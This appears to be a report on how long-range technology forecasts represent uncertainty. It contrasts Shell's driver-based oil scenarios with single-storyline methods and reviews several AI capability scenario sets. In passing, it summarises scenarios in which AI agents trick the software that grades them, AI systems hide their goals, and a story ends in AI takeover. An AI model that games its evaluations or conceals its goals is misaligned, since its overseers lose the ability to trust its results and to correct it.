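# Several causal drivers or one varied storyline: how long-range technology forecasts represent uncertainty

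## The two methods and the words used to describe them

A long-range technology forecast estimates what a technology will be able to do, or what it will cost, years or decades from now. Oil companies, energy agencies, climate scientists and AI researchers all produce such forecasts. A single prediction that far ahead is almost certain to be wrong, so forecasters need to show how wrong it could be. One method is to build several futures driven by different causes. Another is to write one account of what happens and vary its dates, numbers or ending.

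### One question, answered both ways

A forecast of how capable AI systems will be in ten years depends heavily on how capability is measured. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The paper is a review from the research organisation RAND, and language models mostly drafted it under human direction. This section uses the review's measure, which is whether systems can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

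A forecaster might answer with a single story in which companies keep spending more on computing power, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and the systems eventually meet the yardstick. The central date is 2033, but it could be as early as 2029 or as late as 2040 (these dates are invented for the example). In 2036, the systems have already met the yardstick if the early or central date is right, but are still four years from meeting it if the late date is right. In all three versions the same firms do the same things for the same reasons, and only the timing differs.

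Another forecaster might start from the causes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment in hardware and more efficient algorithms to get one growth rate for *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. It estimates this rate at about tenfold a year. Computing power in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so algorithms account for the remaining factor of roughly 2.5. Both rates are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the past yearly gain from algorithms anywhere between twofold and sixfold. According to the report, continued exponential growth in the main inputs is technically feasible until around 2030. Experts disagree about whether energy limits and scarce data will force a change of approach after that.

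Spending could stall, in which case training compute might only double each year. Algorithmic progress could also speed up to the top of that range, or both could happen.

| Future | Training compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | 4× | 2.5× | about 10 billion times today's |
| Spending stalls | 2× | 2.5× | about 10 million times |
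| Algorithms speed up | 4× | 6× | about 63 trillion times |
| Both | 2× | 6× | about 62 billion times |

These figures are illustrative, and the last column should not be read as a measure of capability. The future in which spending stalls and algorithms advance rapidly ends up within a factor of about six of the one in which trends continue, in a table whose extremes are more than a millionfold apart. The two futures would be hard to tell apart on a chart of effective compute, but they would be very different to live in. If trends continue, the firms that can pay for the biggest data centres will probably lead. In the other future, good ideas count for more than budgets, so a small firm or a poorer country might lead instead.

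### Scenarios, drivers and kinds of uncertainty

A *scenario* is a description of a possible future and of how the present leads to it. Each row of the table becomes a scenario once somebody adds that explanation. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, states that scenarios should rest on coherent and consistent assumptions about driving forces, and that they are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is. Both "AI systems will meet the yardstick by 2033" and "there is a 50% chance that they will" are forecasts. The IPCC also uses the word *projection* for a path that holds only if its assumptions do.

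Writers on AI use these terms more loosely. For example, Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners treat forecasts as scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

A *storyline*, or "narrative", is the chain of causes and events in a scenario. A *driver* is a causal factor whose course affects which future comes about. The table has two drivers, spending on computing power and the pace of algorithmic progress. The *base case* is the central version of a forecast, with higher and lower versions on either side. In the single story it is the 2033 date, and in the table it is the row where trends continue.

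A base case need not be the most likely case. The closest IPCC term, *reference scenario*, means only a starting point for comparison. An author who does mean "most likely" must still choose between the *mode*, the single most likely value, and the *median*, which has half the probability on each side. The two can differ because the yardstick could come decades late but not decades early. A forecaster may therefore think 2031 is the most likely single year for it and still give even odds that it comes after 2033.

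In this report, *driver-based scenarios* are a set of futures in which several drivers take different courses, so the causal story differs between futures. *Single-storyline sampling* varies dates, numbers or endings but keeps the main causal story the same.

Forecasters can face two kinds of uncertainty, and the difference matters for choosing between these methods. *Parameter uncertainty* means not knowing the right numbers to put into a model or story, such as whether algorithms will improve twofold or sixfold a year. *Structural uncertainty* means not knowing which model or story is right. For example, choosing a growth rate doesn't settle whether algorithmic progress depends on having more computing power for experiments or could advance quickly without it once AI systems do the research.

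### Different worlds

The best-known statement of the contrast comes from Pierre Wack, an economist who developed scenario planning with Ted Newland at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. The profile *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) quotes and stresses his line that good scenarios describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world". In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) criticized the usual alternative. He argued that putting the 1995 price of oil at $20 or at $40 a barrel only attaches numbers to an uncertainty that everybody can already see, and gives managers nothing to act on. The same criticism can be made of a forecast that gives three dates for the same AI story.

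Conversely, several different worlds can lead to the same outcome. *Rethinking scenarios* asks readers to suppose that in five years they have to pay for Google search, and to explain why. Perhaps governments short of cash introduced new taxes. Perhaps a fuel shortage made the company's server farms too expensive to keep search free, or a much better algorithm let it charge for premium results. A company would prepare differently for each case.

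Wack also distinguished scenarios from *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing one input and seeing how much the result changes. Futurescreening (2015), summarising a study of Wack's papers by Thomas Chermack and Laura Coons, explains that he did so because a single variable never changes alone in the real world. *The Limitations of Sensitivity Analysis*, cost-estimating guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, similarly warns that changing one factor at a time does not reveal the overall range of an estimate. Finding that range requires changing many factors at once.

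The AI example shows how much this matters. When spending stalls in the table, the growth of training compute drops from fourfold to twofold a year, while algorithms still improve 2.5-fold. But researchers need computing power to try out new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this dependence into their model, so that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of algorithmic progress. (The halving is on a logarithmic scale, where twofold is half of fourfold.) With this dependence added to the table, algorithms improve only about 1.6-fold a year during the stall. Effective compute then grows 3.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, and after ten years it has risen about 100,000 times instead of ten million. Changing spending alone would therefore understate the effect of the stall by a factor of about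 a hundred.

The same dependence makes it harder to justify the scenario in which spending stalls but algorithmic progress speeds up anyway. A forecaster who keeps it has to explain where the extra progress comes from.

### Causal stories and probabilities

People often mix up two questions about a set of futures: whether the causal story changes from one future to the next, and whether the author assigns probabilities to them.

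Forecasts built on different stories and forecasts built on a single model can both be made with or without probabilities. According to Harvard Business Review's *Living in the Futures* (2013), the American practice of scenario planning that began with Herman Kahn came to assign degrees of likelihood to outcomes, while Newland and Wack avoided probabilistic forecasts and asked first that a scenario be plausible. Because Wack's school is the famous one, people can easily assume that scenarios have different stories and no probabilities, and that any forecast with probabilities must be a single model.

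| | No probabilities | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Same causal story** | High, middle and low price cases | A Monte Carlo model |
| **Different causal stories** | A two-by-two grid of drivers | A set of weighted storylines |

High, middle and low price cases keep one account of a market and change a single input. A *Monte Carlo simulation* varies many inputs at once. A computer runs the same model thousands of times, drawing each input at random from a stated range, and the analyst estimates probabilities from the spread of results. A two-by-two grid combines two drivers, each with two possible courses, to describe four futures. The AI table above is one such grid. Weighted storylines assign probabilities to futures of this kind, such as a 50% chance that trends continue and a 20% chance that spending stalls.

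A grid does not guarantee different stories. The handbook *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* warns that axes with yes-or-no ends easily produce a good future, a bad one and the status quo, and it advises making the two ends of each axis different in kind. Wack criticized his own first grid, which crossed the supply of natural gas with the future of French oil regulation, for only combining obvious uncertainties. The four boxes are also not mutually exclusive. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* points readers to a method that connects scenario planning with Monte Carlo simulation, and an analyst could easily run a separate simulation within each of several storylines.

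### Many drivers and one causal structure

The model of Whitfill and colleagues is harder to place. It forecasts the *time horizon* of AI agents, a measure from the testing organisation METR: the length of software task that agents complete with 50% reliability. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute for training, E the compute for experiments and A the multiplier from better algorithms. The model has two equations:

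Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The time horizon depends on effective compute, and the speed of algorithmic progress depends on how much computing power goes into experiments (E) and how far algorithms have already come (A). β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ determines how much extra experiments help. After a fairly short adjustment, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, and if the steady trends of 2019–2025 reflect a stable relationship, then the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

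Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, models can complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The 2029 and 2033 dates both depend on the 2019–2025 pace, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, so the gap between them is more informative than the dates themselves. As a check, they compare models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rises with training compute in nearly straight lines of similar slope, with some flattening at the top. They do not call this evidence decisive.

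If a computer drew β, λ and the path of spending at random ten thousand times, compute would be the bottleneck in every one of the resulting futures. The treatment of uncertainty would still look thorough, because the dates might spread over half a century and several drivers would move together, as Wack wanted. But the second equation has no place for research labour, so none of these futures would have AI systems taking over the research and pushing progress ahead without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues call this possibility a software-only singularity, and present their forecast as conditional on it not happening.

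An appendix to their paper makes the model's structure more flexible by replacing E with a mixture of experimental compute and human research labour, in which a number α sets the weight on labour. As α approaches zero, the model reduces to the original. A modeller could also sample α from a distribution, which would turn some of the structural uncertainty into parameter uncertainty. This technique is useful, but it only works for structures the modeller has already thought of. The mixture still does not cover the software-only case, which would require a further equation in which better AI systems supply the labour.

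Counting drivers is therefore a poor way to classify a forecast. A better test is whether any of its futures could come about through a mechanism the others lack.

### What "capturing uncertainty" can mean

Someone who says a forecast "captures the uncertainty" may mean that its range will contain the outcome, that its probabilities are correct, or that a plan made with its help will still work if something unexpected happens.

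The easiest of these to check is whether a range contained the outcome. Wack reproduced one major oil company's 1978 range for world oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside it. *Coverage*, the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the ranges a method gave, extends this check from one forecast to many. But a forecaster can always increase coverage by widening the ranges. A range from 2027 to 2150 may well contain the year in which AI systems meet the yardstick, but it would be too wide to help anyone make a decision.

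Correct probabilities are a stricter requirement. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time, and 80% ranges should contain the true value about 80% of the time. Checking this takes a long run of forecasts whose outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting of human-level AI has no such record to calibrate on, so any precise probability in this field rests on judgement that nobody has been able to check. That judgement probably also produces ranges that are too narrow, since MIT Sloan Management Review notes that overconfidence has this effect when people estimate future change.

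A plan can survive surprises without a range or a probability. Sarma and colleagues say a strategy should be flexible enough to change its objectives, adaptive enough to respond to events nobody foresaw, and robust to shocks. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, Wack judged scenarios by whether they left out events that later proved important and whether they led managers to act differently. A government that has worked out what it would do if AI spending stalled may cope quite well with a chip embargo that appeared in none of its scenarios. If the same government had instead planned around three dates, even with perfect probabilities, it might have no plan for the embargo, because all three dates assume that spending continues.

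## Building scenarios from several drivers

To build scenarios with different causes, planners usually follow a six-step procedure for finding those causes and combining them. Shell's planners followed much of this procedure in 1970 and 1971 but produced scenarios that managers could not use.

### The procedure

Planners begin by listing the forces that could change the answer to their question. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, started with 25 forces for a set of AI scenarios it wrote for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. These included the supply of chips, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and whether half of Americans come to see AI systems as conscious.

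The planners then take out whatever is already settled. Wack used the term *predetermined elements* for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. A predetermined element belongs in every scenario, so it can't be one of the drivers that distinguish them. For example, in *Plateau*, one of the stories in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, funding for AI dries up in a downturn, but companies still train far larger models in 2026 because they had already funded the data centres and started building them.

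The list of uncertain forces is usually still too long, so planners keep the ones that matter most and are hardest to predict. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) calls these "critical uncertainties". Planners also look for forces that can change independently, because two that always change together are effectively one. Partly for this reason, the Centre for Future Generations cut its list from 25 forces to nine. For example, it dropped job losses because it saw them as mostly a result of how autonomous AI systems become.

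The next step is to combine the courses that the drivers might take, most simply in a two-by-two grid. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, gives an example of what looking at one driver alone would miss. It combines the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) with the difficulty of making such systems safe. Somebody who looks only at dates might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but the same person might want it sooner if safety turned out to be easy.

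The number of combinations grows quickly as drivers are added. Hua and Belfield studied how well European competition law would work under different courses of AI development, using variables that give 486 combinations. According to Convergence Analysis, they assessed nearly every variable separately and so lost the benefit of combining them. The group puts the limit for reasoning through combinations by hand at about four to six drivers. With more drivers, planners need other methods, such as a computer search.

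Planners then try to write a story for each surviving combination, and drop those that turn out to have no believable explanation. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its stories year by year, and several of them start the same way and diverge after some event.

Finally, planners name early signs, which are things people would soon see in one future but not in the others. Signs are most useful when they help identify a cause. If AI progress stops for lack of data, researchers should see larger training runs bring smaller gains while money is still plentiful. If investors leave first, funding should fall while larger runs still bring substantial gains. A chart of AI capability might look the same in both cases, so it would be a poor sign.

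### Shell's first two attempts

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that covered the next six years and, as Wack admits, implicitly assumed "more of the same". Then an experimental study of the year 2000 concluded that the oil market would turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market, with sudden jumps in price. Shell asked roughly a dozen of its operating companies and business sectors to try looking 15 years ahead. Wack's team at the French company decided to test Herman Kahn's scenario approach.

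France had two large uncertainties for an oil company. Natural gas was the only fuel that could compete with oil, and nobody knew how much of it there would be. French law also favoured national oil companies and held down Shell's market share, but membership of the European Community might force the government to liberalise. The team crossed the two:

| | Oil regime stays the same | Oil regime liberalised |
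|---|---|---|
| **Plenty of gas** | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
| **Little gas** | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |

The first difficulty was that planning each future in Shell's normal detail would have nearly quadrupled the work. This later led the company to build flexible simulation models and keep specialists who could work out consequences quickly. The bigger problem was that the grid led only to strategies that Wack calls obvious, simplistic and conflicting. For example, Shell should presumably expand in France if there was little gas and a liberal regime, and hold back if there was plenty of gas and no reform. Managers could have worked this out without the grid, and they still had no basis for choosing between the two strategies.

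The 1971 set was more ambitious. Its first scenario assumed no surprises and was taken almost unchanged from the old planning system. In the second, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax revenue when the Teheran price agreement was renegotiated in 1975, and the world economy slowed. In the third, the economy grew half as fast as in the first, with trade barriers and a growing preference for leisure. In the fourth, coal and nuclear power grew by displacing oil.

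Wack thought this set fitted most definitions of what scenarios should be, since it covered a wide range of possible futures and each scenario was internally consistent. But Shell's top managers could not draw any strategy from it either.

The managers were used to uncertainty, as they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there. They could use geological theories, comparable rock structures and familiar ways of spreading the risk to weigh Brazil against the North Sea. But Wack says the 1971 scenarios presented "the raw uncertainties" without any basis for exercising judgement.

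The 1971 scenarios suggest that having different causes is not enough. A tax rise, a slump in growth and the spread of rival fuels are different mechanisms, so each future could come about in a way that the others could not. But the scenarios did not explain why a given mechanism would operate. All four also assumed that the producers would raise their take in 1975, so the set offered no way to test that assumption.

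### Three miracles

For the 1972 scenarios, the planners went through the oil-producing countries one at a time and considered what each government, as the decision-maker, would want.

Iran's oil reserves would keep growing for about five years and then shrink, so the number of years they would last at current output fell sharply in all of the 1971 scenarios. It would make sense for Iran to stop expanding production and start raising prices. Wack insists that such a policy had nothing to do with hostility to the West, and that Shell's planners would have done the same in Iran's place. Saudi Arabia had a different reason to limit production. By the oil companies' reasoning, it would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but in most scenarios that would earn more than the country could usefully spend. Its oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, remarked that oil left in the ground would be far more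 profitable than money in the bank.

The planners used another two-by-two grid to sort exporting countries, rather than futures, by the size of their reserves and their ability to spend the revenue. Wack concluded that no country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money, so the countries that could produce more had little reason to do so. If populous Indonesia had owned Saudi Arabia's oil, supply might have kept up with demand.

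Meanwhile, the importers needed more oil every year. American natural gas production levelled off in 1972 under price controls, and nuclear plants were coming online too slowly to fill the gap. In Japan, where the economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year, demand for oil rose by about 20%. In 1971 it had seemed uncertain whether supply would keep up, but now a shortfall looked almost predetermined.

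In September 1972, the planners presented six scenarios in two families, A and B. In the three A scenarios, supply was disrupted around 1975, and either private enterprise, governments or nobody dealt with the problem. In the B scenarios, there was somehow enough energy. One required about ten years of low growth, and another required producers and consumers to be unusually reasonable with each other.

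The third, B3, was the "three-miracles" scenario, in which oil supply grew to meet demand. The first miracle was geological, because enough oil had to be found in every oil province, and Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each. As an illustration (not Shell's figure), the chance of success in just three provinces would be below 3% if their odds were independent. B3 also called for 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada, which Wack calls clearly impossible. The second miracle was political, since producers would have to pump out their only valuable resource to suit their customers while inflation eroded the proceeds. The third miracle was that spare capacity would never be needed, since none would remain. This required that there be no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unexpected peak in demand.

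B3 was close to what most of Shell already believed. Wack sums up the company's outlook as "explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers, and expand markets", and B3 described the conditions needed for that strategy to succeed. In the 1971 set, the surprise-free future had been one of four scenarios, and managers could accept it without asking what conditions it required.

So besides crossing the obvious uncertainties, planners have to work out what the main actors want and can do, and then question the forecast that everyone takes for granted just as hard. AI forecasters could do this with their own base case. Training compute that grows fourfold a year will be about a million times larger after ten years, but calling that future "trends continue" makes it sound cautious. Forecasters who wrote it out in the manner of B3 would have to explain who pays for the machines, where the electricity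 comes from and why investors stay patient.

The planners also used early signs to revise the 1972 set. The low-growth scenario had seemed plausible during the downturn of 1971, but by 1972 there were signs of an economic boom, and a year later the planners dropped the scenario.

### What Shell did with them

The scenarios impressed top management, which extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies and decided to warn the governments of the main consuming countries. The next layer of managers sat through unusually long meetings and seemed to appreciate them. Yet Wack reports that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard, which shocked him. In hindsight he thought six scenarios were far too many, and regretted that none had a proper name to convey what drove it. He also decided that he had been pursuing the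 wrong goal, and that a good document was worth little unless it changed how managers pictured their business.

The 1973 scenarios were therefore simpler. The planners dropped the B family and treated a disruption as certain, though they did not know when it would come or how high prices would go. The response still varied, with some governments leaving matters to the market and others intervening. The planners were also more direct with managers, telling those in exploration that they were about to lose most of their concessions and those in refining and marketing that their industry was about to become a low-growth one.

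Shell then began varying the date of the disruption. The planners added two "phantom" scenarios, which they considered illusions, in which it came five or 15 years late. Five years was about how long it took to bring a new facility into service, and 15 years was how long it took to pay it off. Shell used the phantoms to measure how much it would regret preparing for a crisis that failed to arrive. Three further simulations put the oil shock before, during and after a cyclical downturn. This single-storyline sampling was sensible because the earlier work on causes had given the planners a story they trusted, and they still needed to know how badly getting the timing wrong could hurt the company.

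The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than the A family of scenarios had placed it. Wack says the 1973 scenarios finally got through to managers, but also that the events of October convinced any who still doubted. We can't tell from his account how much the scenarios persuaded managers and how much the embargo did. He was also judging his own work, twelve years later. His evidence about why the first two sets of scenarios failed is more convincing, because he had no reason to invent failures.

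### Five sets of AI scenarios

Most recent AI scenarios come from teams that know this history, but their scenario sets still differ greatly in what they vary. Readers can check this by comparing each pair of scenarios in a set to see whether they differ in cause or only in speed.

The simplest case is the economist Anton Korinek's article *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, which, according to Convergence Analysis, considers business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. At the other extreme, Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* keeps the date nearly fixed and changes the cause. Transformative AI (TAI) means systems that change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and they arrive by 2035 in all seven of its scenarios. The sets from the Centre for Future Generations and the Government Office for Science fall between these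 extremes. So does *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four rates of progress.

| Set | Drivers | Scenarios | What differs between them | Does the cause of progress change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek | Arrival date of AGI | 3 | The date | No |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Speed of AI progress | 4, with 8 variants | The speed; in the variants, mostly which abilities lead or lag | Within scenarios more than between them |
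| Government Office for Science | Capability, access, security, adoption, job displacement, global cooperation | 5 | Speed in three steps, then how society uses and controls AI | Between some |
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine, presented as two: speed of automated research and concentration of control | 5, with 2 endings each | Technical limits, who leads, how states react | Yes |
| Convergence Analysis | Compute scaling, indirect and direct recursive improvement | 7 | The route to TAI by 2035 | Yes, with one exception |

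A government can use Korinek's three scenarios to judge how urgent AGI might be. But they resemble Wack's example of oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, because the three labels don't identify what would bring AGI in five years instead of 20. A reader would not know which developments to watch for.

Hobbs and colleagues give several possible explanations for each scenario. In *Progress Stalls*, AI capabilities in 2030 are much the same as in 2025. This might happen because larger models stop bringing gains, because developers run out of data or computing power, because investors leave, or because public caution or government policy halts development. They add that a technical stall could also coincide with high investment and broad public acceptance. The scenario therefore covers both a world where investors have left and the public is hostile and one where AI companies still have plenty of money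 and customers. The difference would matter greatly to a finance ministry, but the scenario's name doesn't indicate which situation applies.

The choice makes more sense given the paper's purpose, which is to describe what AI systems could do by 2030. For that purpose, the speed of progress matters more than its cause. Hobbs and colleagues score each future on nine OECD indicators, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, and most of their eight variants change the mix of abilities. In *Simple Robots*, for instance, overall progress slows but machines learn to cope with changing weather, lighting and clutter.

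Scenarios that differ in speed are at least easy to check against events. In *Progress Stalls*, the longest software task that AI systems complete half the time levels off at about four hours of human work, twice the figure in the studies the OECD paper used. The paper's evidence ran to October 2025. The Government Office for Science cites a METR estimate of about 12 hours for February 2026, the month the paper came out. For software tasks, a plateau at the 2025 level was therefore already out of date. Progress could still stall later at a higher level, and the 12-hour figure doesn't show which cause would be responsible.

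The Government Office for Science gives one pair of scenarios different causes and another pair the same cause. AI progress slows after 2028 in both *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, and the two descriptions of what AI can do by 2030 are almost identical. In *Slow Burn*, progress slows because of limited computing power, the limits of current designs and a shortage of good data for specialised work. In *Open Frontier*, conflict between states disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce. Businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and these models nearly catch up with closed ones. China becomes the main supplier outside the United States and Europe, and cyberattacks generally outpace defences.

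In *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, AI progress continues for the same reasons, described in nearly the same words. The scenarios differ in what firms do with AI. In *Augmented Growth*, legal and social pressures keep people involved in most tasks, scarce computing power limits automation, and unemployment stays stable. In *Transformation Economy*, AI workers cost much less than human ones, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and UK unemployment reaches recession levels. An employment ministry would probably find this the most useful comparison in the set, though it explains little about why AI advances.

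The Centre for Future Generations treated its nine drivers as yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI systems can speed up AI research at least threefold. This gives 512 combinations of answers. It left out factors that it considered "upstream", such as the shortage of training data, the supply of chips and a global economic crisis, because they work mainly through something else. The combinations therefore cover whether automated research arrives but omit most of the reasons why it might not.

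Writing a scenario as a story brings the reasons back in. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Plateau* scenario, developers run out of good data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest amid trade war and recession. This account is believable and differs from the other scenarios, but it describes only one way to reach a plateau. A government that prepared for it might be unprepared for a plateau that began with a blockade of Taiwan, even though a blockade was on the original list of 25.

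The two endings of *Plateau* are more inventive, because the causal driver changes partway through a single scenario. A leading company gambles on a training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and people keep using the modest tools they have. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, and within months hackers are running uncensored copies.

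The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios before estimating the compute used in the largest training runs. In its estimates, this compute initially grows 2.5-fold a year in *Plateau* and 3.5-fold in the fastest scenario. *Diplomacy* and *Arms Race* both start at 3.25-fold, and growth then slows at nearly the same rate in each, even though states cooperate in the first and prepare to fight in the second.

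*Pathways to short TAI timelines* separates two engines of progress. One is compute scaling, in which models improve as developers train them with more computing power. The other is recursive improvement, in which progress in AI feeds further progress. That can happen indirectly, for example when AI products attract money that pays for more computing power, or directly, when AI systems take over AI research. Convergence Analysis builds five scenarios from a tree of questions about these mechanisms:

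- *Straight Path*: compute scaling runs into no serious obstacle and is enough by itself.
- *Rising Tide*: scaling runs into an obstacle, and indirect feedback overcomes it.
- *New Spark*: indirect feedback is too weak, but AI systems take over enough research to keep progress at its current pace.
- *New Engine*: the same thing happens, and progress accelerates.
- *Dual Engine*: scaling continues and AI systems also speed up research.

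Two more scenarios, *New Spark* and *New Engine*, rely on a new approach to AI. Most of the scenarios differ in mechanism, but these two share a mechanism and differ in how strong it is. The early signs differ too. In *Straight Path*, observers would see larger training runs continue to improve AI. In *New Spark*, they would see a slowdown first and might relax just before progress resumed.

Convergence Analysis also argues that having so many plausible routes should strengthen belief in TAI by 2035. Learning of new routes should do so for a reader who had thought of only one, but the number of scenarios is not evidence in itself, because an author can always split one route into two that share its original probability. TAI arrives by 2035 in every scenario in the set, so readers should not treat the set as the full range of outcomes, which it was never meant to show.

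### Who chooses the drivers

All of these scenario sets depend on which uncertainties someone chose to list. In 2023, the Government Office for Science combined five uncertainties into 32 possible scenarios, eliminated the implausible and incoherent ones to leave 13, and asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the exercise. This is a reasonable way to get a useful set, but the experts could only choose among futures that the five listed uncertainties allowed.

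The choice of drivers affects which futures the scenarios cover, as a change in the 2026 edition shows. The earlier edition treated job displacement as part of adoption. After peer reviewers commented, the Government Office for Science separated the two, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. The new edition also adds a scenario, *Augmented Growth*, with high adoption and low displacement, which would have had no obvious place under the old list of drivers.

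The Centre for Future Generations consulted 20 experts but excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry, to limit commercial influence. As a result, nobody who was building the systems at the time helped to judge the scenarios. In the first drafts, an arms race led to acute conflict between the United States and China. Some reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the Centre wrote both scenarios. With different reviewers, it might not have included the standoff.

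Planners also leave out scenarios for reasons other than likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations excluded the scenario in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. This is defensible when the scenarios are meant to help governments prepare, but a reader who took them for a survey of what could happen might conclude that powerful open models always lead to large-scale misuse.

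The think tank may have excluded other futures by accident. It ruled out any world that has no international agreement, one developer at least a year ahead of everyone else, and an American lead over China of less than a year. The last two conditions seem to contradict each other only if the leading developer is assumed to be American. Under the think tank's own definitions, a world with a Chinese developer at least a year ahead would satisfy both, so the rule removes that world too.

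A grid with two axes makes all of this worse, because any driver that is not on an axis must either stay the same in all four futures or change along with one of the drivers that are, and readers often can't tell which. The Centre for Future Generations presents its five scenarios as the product of two variables, the pace of progress (fast or gradual) and the control of it (centralised or decentralised). Two variables with two values each give only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share a combination and differ in something else.

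Five scenarios are too few to separate the effects of six drivers. *Take-Off* is the only scenario on the fastest of the Government Office for Science's three trajectories, and in it AI systems also hide their goals and states race each other at the expense of safety. Because the set has no fast future without a race, a policymaker cannot tell which dangers come from speed and which from the race. The scenarios also generally assume that more capable AI will find more users, a similar limitation that the Office acknowledges. Law, cost or culture could keep a very capable system out of most workplaces, but none of the five scenarios covers that case.

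Adding scenarios to separate the drivers soon produces too many to manage. Six drivers on the Office's five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, and Wack found that even six scenarios were too many for Shell's managers. Shell made more progress by finding out what Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted, which neither axis of its first grid covered.

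## Writing one storyline and varying it

A forecaster can write one long story by starting in the present, describing the most plausible next few months, and working out what would probably follow, and can then vary it. This lets the forecaster put off deciding which uncertainties matter, which planners who build a grid have to do at the start. The best-known AI forecasts of this kind come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues.

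### The procedure

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote an imagined history of 2022, then wrote each following year through 2026 as if the previous years had happened as described. He worked forwards because most authors choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it, and real events don't unfold that way.

Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland later turned the method into a workshop exercise. Romeo Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) reprints the instructions. Participants first picked either the year they thought superintelligence was most likely to arrive or the year by which they gave it even odds. Superintelligence here means AI that is at least as good as the best people at nearly all mental tasks and much better at most of the important ones. Participants then had two hours to write five stages leading from the present to superintelligence, or to an explanation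 of why nobody would build it by 2074.

Participants tried to write a story at least as likely as any similarly detailed story they could think of. Removing details did not count as an improvement. A very unlikely story can pass this test. For example, if there are 99 equally detailed stories, one with a 2% chance and the rest with 1% each, the 2% story passes.

An author can get several futures from one story by rewriting it with different dates, splitting it into branches, or giving it to other people to develop. Kokotajlo's team found that even changing the dates took a lot of work.

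### The 2021 story

In *What 2026 looks like*, chatbots are entertaining but erratic in 2022. Hype grows in 2023 and fades in 2024. AI systems can play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, and useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

Writing year by year led Kokotajlo to questions he had not planned to ask. Once hundreds of millions of people in his story were talking to chatbots, he had to decide how the chatbots would answer when users asked whether they had feelings. Companies might train them to deny it, but users would find that boring and look for ways around it. In the story, the companies compromise by having chatbots give a disclaimer and then talk about their feelings anyway. A planner listing drivers in 2021 could easily have missed this question, and Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he thought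 of it only because he had reached that part of the story.

The story stops at 2026, but Kokotajlo had drafted part of 2027. In a later note on the post, he says his median for advanced AI was about 2029 when he wrote the story, yet its events led to an AI takeover in 2027. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, so he published the rest without it. OpenAI hired him a year later, and *Introducing AI 2027* explains that he could not speculate as freely in public while he worked there.

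### A shared trunk and two endings

Kokotajlo published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 with a new nonprofit. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, he wrote the content with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a more engaging style.

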